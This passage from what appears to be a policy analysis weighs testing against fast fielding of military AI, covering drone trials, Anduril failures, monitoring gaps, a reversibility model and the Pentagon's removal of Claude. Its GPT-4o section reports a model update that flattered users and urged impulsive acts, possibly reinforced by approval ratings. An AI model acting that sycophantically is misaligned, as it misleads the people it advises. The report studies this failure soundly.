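CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of successful attacks from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so that one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. The size of the gain depends on the starting point. In GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*, a Ukrainian official put the hit rate of manually flown drones at 30–50% in 2024. Using the middle of each range, the gain is fivefold from CSIS's starting point (15% to 75%) but less than twofold from the official's (40% to 75%). CSIS relied on interviews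 with officials and manufacturers. It also said that Ukrainian forces expected a hit within a "reasonable radius" instead of at a precise point, which may be good enough against a parked truck but not against a tank's engine.

The defence ministry says that hits by AI-guided drones increased tenfold in 2026. The figure doesn't include a hit rate, so the drones may have got better, the army may have used many more of them, or both.

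In September 2026 the ministry and Brave1 ran a large test of AI guidance with one scenario and one pass mark for every manufacturer, which their feedback loop had lacked. Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* reports that each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot's help. A company passed if it hit the target twice in up to three attempts, and six of the seven companies did. The ministry said it needed such tests to buy the most effective products as quickly as possible.

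The country with perhaps the best system for learning from use still saw reason to test drones before buying them. Three attempts give little information about a drone's hit rate. A drone that hits 80% of the time has a 90% chance of passing, one that hits half the time has a 50% chance, and one that hits 30% of the time still has a 22% chance. But the test gives every product the same task. Battlefield reports cannot do this, because one unit may have attacked trucks in the open while another attacked camouflaged guns under heavy jamming.

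### Imported drones that failed on arrival

The American company Anduril sent about 40 of its Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine early in the war. They performed poorly under Russian jamming and frustrated the soldiers who used them, according to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite-navigation jamming could disrupt a flight. Anduril replied that everyone had problems with jamming at the time.

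According to Martin Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company says it paid to keep engineers in Ukraine almost continuously and substantially redesigned Ghost using what they found. The new version, Ghost X, reached the front in December 2023, 22 months after the full-scale invasion began. Anduril says it solved the earlier problems. Learning from use worked here, but the redesign took far longer than a software patch, which a manufacturer can sometimes make in a few days.

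Altius, a larger Anduril drone that can carry explosives, was also vulnerable to jamming, and Ukrainian forces stopped using it, according to Keegan's *WSJ: Anduril’s weapons systems have failed during several tests*. Anduril had sent about 100 in 2023. Britain later announced a £30 million contract, paid for by an international fund, to send more advanced ones, and its defence ministry told Reuters that the Ukrainian navy was satisfied with them.

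Several groups bore the consequences of the early failures. Anduril paid for its engineers, and foreign governments paid for at least some of the later drones. Ukrainian units spent time learning and flying equipment that did not work against Russian jamming, and went without whatever information or attacks they had expected from it. A trial against realistic jamming would probably have exposed much of the problem. Testers could not have copied every Russian method, but the basic ones would have been enough if the drones failed against them.

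### Anduril's trials in 2025

The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) reported several failures of Anduril systems in American trials. In May, more than a dozen drone boats running the company's Lattice software stopped during a Navy exercise and became a hazard to other vessels. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reported that the boats idled automatically because they had not followed their instructions. In August, an interceptor drone crashed during a counter-drone test in Oregon and started a 22-acre fire.

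Anduril answered that trials are meant to find faults. "We do fail … a lot," it wrote, adding that the reported cases were a small part of the thousands of tests its engineers run each year. In Chomsky's account of the reply, several boats had to be towed ashore because of a software fault, which the company fixed before testing resumed. Madeline Hart, who co-wrote a book with Palantir's chief technology officer, defended Anduril by arguing that it is better for something to explode on a test range than on the battlefield.

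This is a good answer for the boats and the fire, but it is also an argument for testing before use. If a dozen boats had stopped during a real mission, the enemy might have sunk or captured them before anyone could tow them ashore. Trials can still be dangerous. Reuters reported that a drone boat from another company stalled during a Navy test off California in July 2025, and a second boat smashed into it and vaulted over its deck. In a separate test weeks earlier, the captain of a support boat ended up in the water.

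The answer is less convincing for Altius. Anduril had called the drone battle-ready and sent hundreds to Ukraine before November 2025, when one fell 8,000 feet in an Air Force trial. A second spiralled down in a separate test soon afterward. Trial failures are reassuring when they happen before a product is in use, but these happened years after Altius entered use. They might have involved a new version or an unusual launch, in which case they would be weak evidence about the drones already in service.

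Outsiders cannot tell whether testing and repair are making the Altius drone more reliable, because they don't know how often it flies without crashing. Anduril told Reuters that it had flown the drone for more than 2,000 hours but did not give the results. Two crashes in 2,000 hours would mean one every 1,000 hours, while 50 would mean one every 40. To show improvement, Anduril would have to publish when each failure occurred and how many hours the drones had flown by then.

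### Monitoring after release

The Pentagon has promised to learn from use, but it is unclear who will collect the lessons. KJZZ reports that in GAO's October 2026 survey of officials from ten AI projects, six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment. Those teams can warn operators, but the known risks make it more worrying that three of the ten did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment, though a team at an early stage may not have planned that far ahead.

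The Pentagon's responsible-AI principles include real-time monitoring. But they come from a memorandum, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, pointed out that a memorandum is not a binding department instruction. A project can therefore field its system without deciding who will look for failures.

Organizations also have trouble sharing lessons with each other. The Pentagon's working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that they had problems during those months that more collaboration could have helped with. In a separate review of AI purchases, GAO found that the Defense Department and three other agencies had no policy requiring staff to collect lessons learned. An office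 may therefore sign a contract that gives it no right to the data it needs to investigate a failure, even after another office has discovered the same problem in its own contract.

In December 2025, GAO found that Pentagon test policies also left out iterative testing and ongoing user feedback, as Jamison (2025) reports in *GAO Calls on DOW to Modernize Weapon System Testing Policies*. GAO recommended that programs make formal agreements with users on how to gather their feedback. Intelligence agencies have a clearer duty. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) describes a section of the annual defence bill that requires agency heads to track and evaluate their AI's performance, though in general terms such as "efficacy" and "safety".

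Public reporting of incidents depends heavily on journalists. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an international body of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a database of AI incidents. Its entry on Anduril, *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025), is an AI-generated summary of the same failures the press reported. Armed forces have good reason to keep weaknesses secret from an enemy, and Ukraine's military told Reuters that the effectiveness of its weapons is restricted information. But secrecy can also hide failures from other buyers, such as Taiwan, whose army received 131 Anduril drones in 2025.

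### Failures that use hides

Soldiers learn most from use when they can see the result soon after the system acts, as drone pilots often can on video. Even then, they may not learn why a system failed. If the video cuts out and the drone never returns, the crew may be unable to tell whether the cause was jamming, a flat battery or a software fault.

A detector that overlooks targets gives its users no such signal. Suppose the software marks 10,000 images as empty, and 50 of them contain a tank. An analyst who checks 300 of these images at random will find one or two tanks on average. To measure the misses properly, the unit must have people examine thousands of images, which is the work the software was bought to spare them. Few units will do that during a battle unless ordered to.

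The most harmful errors can look like successes. At Minab, the missiles hit the building that planners had chosen, so the strike on the school would have appeared as a success in a record of hits and misses. To learn from such an error, the army has to investigate whether the target's database entry was correct, and then tell the people who are still choosing targets what it found.

Rare failures are hard to recognize when spread across many units. If a fault occurs ten times a month across an army's 500 units, nearly every affected unit will see it only once and may attribute it to bad luck. Engineers can find the pattern if all ten reports reach the same office in a common format.

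Evidence from the field also goes out of date. Ukraine's military says battlefield technology changes every few months, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*. Success in one place also does not guarantee success in another, despite what frontline operators say. Buchatskiy and Honcharuk note that hilly parts of the Ukrainian front have their own communication problems, and that the distances in the Pacific would put small drones at a disadvantage. They also warn that "tested in Ukraine" can mean months of service with frontline units or a single flight in a field near Lviv.

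An army cannot learn about a war from field use before the war starts. In the war with Iran, a repair that took three days would have come too late for every target American forces hit on the first day. Ukraine, by contrast, has had years to improve its drones against the same enemy, and most of its failures have had minor consequences. Failures can do more harm as drones fly further on their own. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, an expert warns that a system error on a 200-kilometre autonomous flight could endanger friendly forces or civilians.

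A short period of testing reduces the number of failures soldiers face while a system improves. On the curve with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, a system fielded without testing will fail about 17 times in its first 300 hours of use. If testers first run it for 100 hours and engineers fix the faults they find, it will fail about 10 times in its first 300 hours of use. The actual reduction would be smaller, because testing on a range will not expose every fault that appears in combat. Staged fielding, which begins with a few users or low-stakes tasks, can catch some of the remaining faults while their consequences are still limited.

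## What can be undone after an AI system is fielded

When an army fields a system early and then discovers a fault, the damage depends largely on whether it can go back. Reversibility is how fully and how cheaply people can undo a system's effects, or the decision to field it. There are three kinds:

- An effect is reversible if people can cancel what the system did. An officer can delete a draft report, but nobody can recall a missile that has landed.
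- A deployment is reversible if people can switch the system off or restore the version they had before.
- Dependence is reversible if the people, skills and equipment needed to do the work without the system still exist.

A military can stop using an AI system after fielding it, but some effects of its use can't be undone. Central Command could have stopped using Maven on the evening of the Minab strike, but that would not have undone the strike.

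Some effects can be reversed only for a while. An officer can easily withdraw a wrong intelligence summary in the first hour, but once ten staffs have copied its figures into their plans, someone has to find and correct each plan.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists worked out in the 1970s why an irreversible step deserves extra caution. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Henry, in work published the same year, studied choices such as whether to develop wild land.

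Suppose a dam would gain 10 if the valley behind it is ordinary, which has a 60% chance, and lose 10 if the valley is precious. Building now is worth 2 on average, which is better than never building. But a one-year survey would show which kind of valley it is. If the planners wait for the survey and build only in an ordinary valley, they can expect 6, or 5 after subtracting 1 for a year without the dam's electricity. Waiting is therefore better than building now, even for planners who do not mind taking risks.

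The advantage of waiting is that the planners can still act on what the survey finds. If engineers could remove the dam and restore the valley for nothing, the planners could build at once and change their minds later. The OECD calls this advantage quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) compares it with later work by Dixit and Pindyck, who found a similar reason for companies to delay investments they cannot reverse.

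An army that delays an AI system often has no opportunity to learn from the delay. If it waits six months without testing anything, it learns little. *Information and the concept of option value* shows that the option value cannot exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole, so an army has little reason to wait for a poor test. If some faults appear only in use, an army may learn more from a small, reversible deployment than from a delay.

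Using a system can make it harder to change. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a "dilemma of control". When a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. A unit could easily drop a planning tool in its first week but would have little reason to. Two years later, it may know the tool's faults well, but it will have arranged its staff and routines around the tool.

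### A model of when to test first

A simple model shows how testability and reversibility together affect the decision. Suppose a system has a 70% chance of working, in which case the army gains 10 compared with going without it. If the system is bad, the army loses 40, or only 5 if it can withdraw the system early. Testing first costs 2 in delay and passes every good system. Then

value of fielding now = 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × L

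value of testing first = 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × (1 − d) × L − 2

where L is the loss from a bad system and d is the share of bad systems that the test catches. Not fielding the system at all counts as 0.

| Test catches | Bad system | Field now | Test first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every bad system | Irreversible (loses 40) | −5 | 5 | Test first |
| Every bad system | Reversible (loses 5) | 5.5 | 5 | Field now, narrowly |
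| Half of bad systems | Irreversible (loses 40) | −5 | −1 | Do not field |
| Half of bad systems | Reversible (loses 5) | 5.5 | 4.25 | Field now |

Testing first is better than fielding now when the loss the test is expected to prevent, 0.3 × d × L, is greater than 2, the loss caused by the delay. A perfect test prevents an expected loss of 12 if the failure is irreversible. If the army can withdraw the system early, the test prevents an expected loss of only 1.5, so it would be worth doing if the delay caused a loss of 1, but not 2.

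These results are based on the assumption that the army notices every failure in time to withdraw the system. If it misses half of them, and each missed failure causes the full loss of 40, the average loss from a bad system rises from 5 to 22.5 and the value of fielding falls from 5.5 to 0.25. Testing first is then better, with a value of 5 if the test catches every bad system and about 1.6 if it catches half.

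With a perfect test, testing a system before fielding it becomes better than skipping the test once about 5% of failures go unnoticed. With a test that catches half of bad systems, the threshold is about 24%. An official who wants to skip testing because a system is easy to switch off therefore also needs evidence that someone will notice when it fails.

The 70% is the least reliable number in the model, because an army that has not tested a system can only guess how likely it is to work. At 90%, fielding now would be worth 5 even if failure were irreversible, and a test that catches half of bad systems would exactly break even. People who are confident in a system will therefore see less reason to test it, whether or not their confidence is justified.

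### Where real systems fall

Testing could reveal Patriot's misclassifications, and its shootdowns could not be undone, so under the model testing should come first. But testing is worthwhile only if the army acts on the results, which it did not do adequately before 2003.

An image classifier that only suggests which photographs analysts should look at first is testable and reversible. Fielding it at once scores slightly better in the model than testing it first, but only because the model includes a penalty of 2 for delay. A unit that already has labelled photographs should probably test the classifier first, since it can do so overnight.

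GenAI.mil is hard to test as a whole because its users invent so many tasks for it. Fielding it early is reasonable for drafting, since users can throw away a bad draft, but less reasonable if someone relies on it to assess the risks of a rifle range, because an injury can't be undone.

An AI agent that plans battles and sends its orders straight to units would be hard to test, and its effects would be hard to reverse. Under the model, the army should not field it. The army could instead look for a better test, or have the agent write drafts that officers have the time and information to check.

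Irreversible effects matter less when each one is small. A crew cannot recover a cheap attack drone that missed a truck, but it can usually send another. If the drone hits a civilian car instead, the loss is much greater. The same weapon can therefore belong in different rows of the table depending on where a unit flies it.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, excessively eager to please, and withdrew the update within days. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

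OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began releasing a model update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems.

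OpenAI could do this because it controlled the servers and still had the old version. Users had only a few days to get used to the new one. The fault was also easy to notice. A model that gave slightly worse medical advice might have stayed in use much longer.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But none of its evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway because the other results were good, a decision it later called wrong.

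OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that trained the model, and it thinks this may have encouraged the sycophancy. It then judged the trial with users partly by the same kind of ratings. Because people often like agreeable answers, a trial that measures approval is a poor way to detect sycophancy.

In terms of the model above, the test missed a bad system and early withdrawal limited the loss. But restoring the old version could not undo decisions people had already made on the new one's advice. OpenAI acknowledged that many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It promised to treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a release and to try an extra test phase with volunteers.

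### Removing Claude from Pentagon systems

The Pentagon took more than seven months to remove Anthropic's model Claude after deciding to stop using it. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Palantir had built it into Maven. By February 2026, Claude was the only AI model in use on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026).

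The dispute began because Pentagon officials wanted Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of the model. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Anthropic's position on the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that the company did not believe Claude was safe for either use, based on its training and testing. Anthropic thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Amodei said military decisions belonged to the Pentagon, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

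The Pentagon maintained that the law should set the limits and that no vendor should "insert itself into the chain of command", as quoted by Fortune (2026). Emil Michael, who led its side of the talks, said Anthropic had suggested that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its restrictions. He also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. In November he said the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Amodei had described the exceptions as narrow and unrelated to operational decisions.

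On February 27, the day before the war with Iran began, Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier on security grounds. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out.

Two courts have reached different results under different laws. In August, a court in California found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might redesign Claude to refuse national security tasks. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear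 the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

Anthropic gave the court evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, change or shut down a Claude model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could do so, and that the appeals court relied instead on Anthropic's control over training and future updates.

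This arrangement protects the military from a supplier that might turn off its software during a war. It also means that if Anthropic discovered a dangerous fault in a deployed model, it could not withdraw the model the way OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update. Anthropic would have to tell the Pentagon and supply a replacement, which the Pentagon and the companies hosting Anthropic's models would test before use.

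A person close to Palantir told Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that swapping one model for another is simple. It takes longer to disconnect each tool built around the old model, obtain security approval for the new one and retrain the people who use it. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, worried that users would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

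In early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reported that the order allowed exemptions only for critical work with no viable alternative. On May 1, the Pentagon increased the number of AI vendors approved for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to War on the Rocks.

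Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other models by September 10 and that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 5, the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, more than five weeks after Hegseth's six-month deadline.

People familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff were still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. This is compatible with Michael's account if the last uses were outside Maven. When asked in November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, Michael said "Not for sort of war activities", which leaves it unclear whether the Pentagon was using Claude for other work.

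Kahn took the delay as evidence that such systems are "not just plug and play". That is probably right, but technical difficulty may not explain the whole delay. The Pentagon was also fighting a war, and Michael was still negotiating with Amodei in early March. The BBC found no clear reason for the missed deadline. Several civilian agencies had cut off access within days, which shows that an embedded model can be switched off quickly if its users are willing to lose its functions for a while. The health department did not tell staff to identify what depended on Claude until after the order to stop using it.

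The change may even have helped some users. Michael said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster, though he had a clear interest in presenting the move as a success. He also said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, regardless of which company made it. Having several approved models makes it easier for the Pentagon to drop a supplier.

The Pentagon depends on AI just as much when it has several suppliers. It replaced Claude with other AI models rather than returning to working without them. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that during the war the military was processing about 1,000 potential targets a day, with AI doing work that used to take days. Without AI, staff would probably have had to consider far fewer targets, which would have forced commanders to slow the campaign.

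Removing Claude could not reverse any strike it had already helped to plan. American forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days, according to War on the Rocks.

### Measures that make fielding easier to undo

With staged fielding, an army widens a system's use only as it gathers evidence. Suppose the army in the model gives an irreversible system to a tenth of its units for as long as a test would take. If the first units expose every bad system and the army stops there, the loss from a bad system is 4 instead of 40. Making the other units wait loses 1.8. Staged fielding is then worth 7 − 1.2 − 1.8 = 4, although not fielding was the best choice when the only alternatives were fielding everywhere or relying on a test that catches half of bad systems.

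If the first units expose only half of the bad systems, the value falls to −1.4. The first stage therefore has to be large enough to reveal rare faults, and someone has to measure the right things. OpenAI tried GPT-4o with a small group of users but measured the wrong things. Staging limits how many units a fault can reach but not how much harm one failure can do, so an air defence battery in the first group could still shoot down an airliner.

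A restore point is a saved copy of an earlier version of the system, with its settings and data, that staff can restore. It helps only if the old version is still authorized to run on the network and people remember how to use it. The old version may also have faults, or the enemy may have learned to defeat it. Restoring it does not remove what the newer version wrote to other systems. If a planning agent added 400 wrong entries to a supply database, those entries will remain after staff restore the old agent. Staff can find them quickly if each entry records which version wrote it.

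Shutting down an AI system prevents further effects but does not undo earlier ones, and it can create new danger. Turning off a chatbot delays some paperwork, but turning off an air defence system may leave a base open to attack. A unit needs a tested fallback before it can safely shut a system down. It also has to decide who may do so, because an operator who must ask headquarters for permission may lose the few minutes in which shutdown would help.

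Restricting an AI system's tasks can prevent some irreversible effects. For example, an agent might be allowed to read a database but not change it, or to prepare an order but not send it. Software can enforce these limits. Anthropic's limits on military use, however, were only contractual, and the company could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used the model. Even enforced limits do not prevent every irreversible effect. An officer who has read a false report may still remember it and base plans on it after deleting the file.

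An expiring approval lets people use a system only until a set date or event, after which continued use requires a new decision. Richard and colleagues argue that the decision to field AI agents should be ongoing, because the agents change in service and some evidence appears only during use. An approval might end after 90 days, or earlier if the vendor replaces the model or the unit moves to a new theatre. This limits how long people can rely on old evidence, but it doesn't undo anything that happens before the approval ends.

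Officials may also renew approvals out of habit or let the date pass, as the Pentagon did with its deadline for removing Claude. Software could stop the system automatically unless a named official renews the approval, but in combat this might leave a unit without the system when it most needs it. It would be safer to begin the review several weeks before the approval ends, while the unit still has time to prepare a replacement.

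None of these measures preserves the skills people need to work without the system. If a third of a unit's analysts leave each year and all their replacements learn the job with AI, then after three years only about 30% of the unit will ever have done the work by hand, and those analysts will be out of practice. Skills can fade even without a new system, as they did among Patriot's control officers.

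A unit can slow this loss by working without the system one day a month, which would take about 5% of its working time. The commander could also use those days to measure how many targets or supply plans the staff can handle on their own, and plan for that pace in case the system fails or has to be withdrawn.

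## The arguments for fielding now and for testing first

In the Department of War's January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth argued for speed, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI research usually means that a system does what its developers and users intend. By that definition, he was accepting more than the risk of ordinary bugs.

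He had made the argument more fully on November 7, 2025, at the National War College, where he said he wanted to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", according to Rev's transcript, *Hegseth at National War College*. Acquisition risk is the chance that the Pentagon spends money on something that arrives late or doesn't work. Operational risk is the chance that forces in the field fail or die, in this case because they lack equipment. He said that an "85% solution" in soldiers' hands is "infinitely better" than an unachievable perfect one that never leaves testing, and that the Pentagon and its suppliers could work on the other 15% over time. A Council on Foreign Relations article also argued that the Pentagon should accept more acquisition risk.

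This is a sound way to decide what to buy. If the Pentagon orders three kinds of drone early and two fail on a test range, it loses money but saves time. But if a unit relies on an untested drone in battle, any failure endangers soldiers, which is the operational risk Hegseth wants to reduce. He therefore also has to show that soldiers are in more danger without the system than from its undiscovered faults.

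It also matters which requirements make up the missing 15%. A drone detector that meets 17 of its 20 requirements may lack a night mode, which its crew can plan around. Or it may mistake friendly drones for hostile ones, and the crew may not know that unless someone has tested it.

The argument for fielding now has four premises: delay leads to deaths or a weaker military position, rivals will not wait, people can fix faults once a system is in use, and skipping tests saves a useful amount of time.

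### What delay costs

Hegseth's example is good evidence for the first premise. The Mine-Resistant Ambush Protected vehicle, or MRAP, is a heavy armoured truck whose V-shaped hull deflects blasts from below. In February 2005, Marine commanders in Iraq urgently requested 1,169 of them because roadside bombs were killing troops in lighter vehicles. Officials in the United States largely left the request unanswered. In May 2007, Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the MRAP the Pentagon's top purchasing priority, and about two years later more than 10,000 were in Iraq and Afghanistan.

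The MRAP is weaker evidence for skipping tests. Officials had lost the two years deciding whether to buy the vehicle, not testing it. Once Gates intervened, the Pentagon ran blast tests while factories were producing vehicles, and dropped designs that failed. GAO concluded in 2009 that the approach had worked, and credited proven technology, a short list of requirements and the use of several manufacturers. An AI model that nobody has tried in the field hardly counts as proven technology.

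The haste still caused problems. Some MRAPs rolled over, and the early models were too heavy for many Afghan roads, so the Pentagon bought a lighter version in 2009. Researchers disagree about how many lives the vehicles saved. Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan argued in *The MRAP Boondoggle* (2012) that MRAPs protected troops little better than medium-armoured vehicles costing about a third as much. Christopher Lamb and Sally Scudder disputed this.

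GAO, which audits the Pentagon, accepts that delay is harmful. Its *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) describes programs that "fail slow" and points out that each month of delay leaves soldiers with older, less capable equipment for longer. But the same report describes a case in which faster delivery would have gained nothing. The Army built nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets for close combat, and they fell so far short of soldiers' needs that they will go into storage. A month's delay deprives soldiers only of what the system would have contributed in that month, and before a trial, officials may not know whether that is a lot, as with the MRAP, or nothing, as with the headset.

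### Whether rivals will wait

Hegseth said in November that America's adversaries were "moving fast". In September 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Two weeks earlier, he had called the department's usual way of doing things "the most risky course of action", according to MeriTalk's *DOD’s AI Push Faces Data, Technology, and Policy Barriers*.

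Stanley made his remark about disarmament in response to calls to slow the development of more capable models across the industry. Testing a finished model for a month before a unit relies on it is a much smaller delay. A rival benefits from that month only if it uses the time to field something that works. Neither Hegseth nor Stanley offered public evidence of how quickly China fields comparable systems or how often those systems fail.

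Jordan Kane and Hamza Chaudhry, writing in War on the Rocks in August 2026, argue that winning depends more on how widely a military can use a capability than on whether it fields it first. If they are right, a month's delay with each model matters less than a shortage of people who can use it properly. Their view fits a long peacetime rivalry better than a war like Ukraine's, where the enemy may change its methods within months and a late system may already be obsolete.

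### How much time skipping a test saves

Testing is only one of the steps that delay a new system, and often not the longest. Hegseth complained in his speech that the Pentagon often took more than 300 days to approve a requirements document, under a process he then abolished. Stanley said in ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* that permission to run software on a military network can take up to 18 months. Kane and Chaudhry cite a mid-2026 survey in which no Pentagon decision-maker reported getting it in under six months.

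Suppose a planning tool needs 15 months for network approval and then one month of testing. Skipping the test would make it available about 6% sooner. If testers did their work during the approval period, skipping the test would save no time.

Kane and Chaudhry therefore want to speed up security approval but leave performance testing unchanged. Security officials check whether the software endangers the network it runs on. They could approve it provisionally and keep monitoring it, which may suit a frequently updated model better than one long review. Testers check whether the software does what its vendor claims, and Kane and Chaudhry write in War on the Rocks that this is the check "that cannot be relaxed". Their proposal weakens the premise for new systems, but less so for updates to a model already on an approved network, where a two-week test would take up nearly half of the 30 days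 that Hegseth allows.

The premise also holds only if a program that skips a step early doesn't lose the time later. Critics of Hegseth's speech worried that systems bought this way might never mature, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth*. Some evidence comes from the middle tier of acquisition, the Pentagon's five-year fast route. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that 18 of the 40 programs that entered this route between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies. In most cases, nobody had yet shown a prototype working in an operational environment, and some technologies had barely progressed beyond the laboratory.

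GAO followed up on such programs and found that seven of the eight still on the fast route had technologies that remained immature. A program to replace the B-52 bomber's engines moved to the ordinary route and is now expected to deliver its first capability 14 years after it began. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter started with mature technologies and reached full-rate production within five years. GAO sees growing evidence that programs on the fast route do not deliver usable systems any faster. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation that such programs start with mature technologies or develop immature ones separately.

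These figures are limited evidence about AI because they cover large weapons such as missiles, satellites and aircraft, where building hardware takes much of the time. The programs with immature technologies were probably also attempting harder things, while the F-15EX is an updated version of a fighter that first flew in the 1970s. The ordinary route is also slow, as the 43 major programs that had reached an initial capability took 11 years on average. Still, the findings show that a program can start quickly, with fewer early trials, and finish late.

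### The July demonstrations

In his AI strategy, Hegseth named seven "pace-setting projects", including the battle-management agents and GenAI.mil, and ordered a first demonstration of each with its intended users within six months, by early July 2026. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed the deadline and has said nothing about the projects' status.

The claim that the department missed its deadline may not hold for every project. *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) described a demonstration of autonomous systems under one of the seven projects, scheduled for June 22–26 in Florida, before the deadline. The Pentagon also unveiled the battle-management agents before the deadline, on June 25, but this was an announcement rather than a demonstration (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle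 Management*).

The public record does not explain the delay. The projects may have been waiting for contracts, data or computing power, or tests may have turned up problems. The power to waive requirements was apparently not enough to keep them on schedule. Kane and Chaudhry blame problems that no waiver can fix, such as a shortage of machine-learning engineers and contracts that give the Pentagon no right to use its own operational data. Congress had also authorized a testing sandbox, an AI evaluation team and an AI oversight committee, but the Pentagon set up none of them by their deadlines.

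### Two weapons repaired in wartime

Ukraine's drone makers have repaired faults in use quickly under favourable conditions. Repairs took much longer on the US Navy's Mark 14 torpedo, where conditions were less favourable. American submarines went to war with it in December 1941, and it had three faults. It ran about 10 feet too deep. Its magnetic exploder, designed to go off beneath a ship's keel, often went off early or not at all. Its backup, a contact exploder, tended to jam on a square hit.

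Each fault made the others harder to find. A torpedo that ran well below a ship never hit it, so crews could not discover that the contact exploder was also defective. Nor could they tell whether a miss was caused by the torpedo or by their aim. The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the torpedo, blamed the crews, according to Clay Blair's *Silent Victory* (1975). In June 1942, Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had torpedoes fired through a fishing net off Australia and found the depth error within days by measuring the depth of the holes. The Navy did not correct the last of the three faults until the autumn of 1943, nearly two years into the war.

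The Navy had years to test the torpedo, so it was not really a product of haste. The Navy chose to save money instead, since each torpedo cost about $10,000. It had tried the magnetic exploder with live warheads only twice, in 1926. Practice torpedoes carried lighter warheads, so they ran at a different depth from the ones crews fired in combat.

The M16 rifle is closer to an example of failure caused by haste. A House subcommittee chaired by Richard Ichord found in 1967 that the main cause of the rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam was a new gunpowder, which the Army had adopted without test results to justify it. Tests with the old powder were of little use in predicting how the rifle would behave with the new one, much as tests of one AI model are of little use in predicting how its replacement will behave. The Army later issued cleaning kits, changed the rifle's mechanism and chrome-plated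 its chamber, and American forces went on using the M16 for decades.

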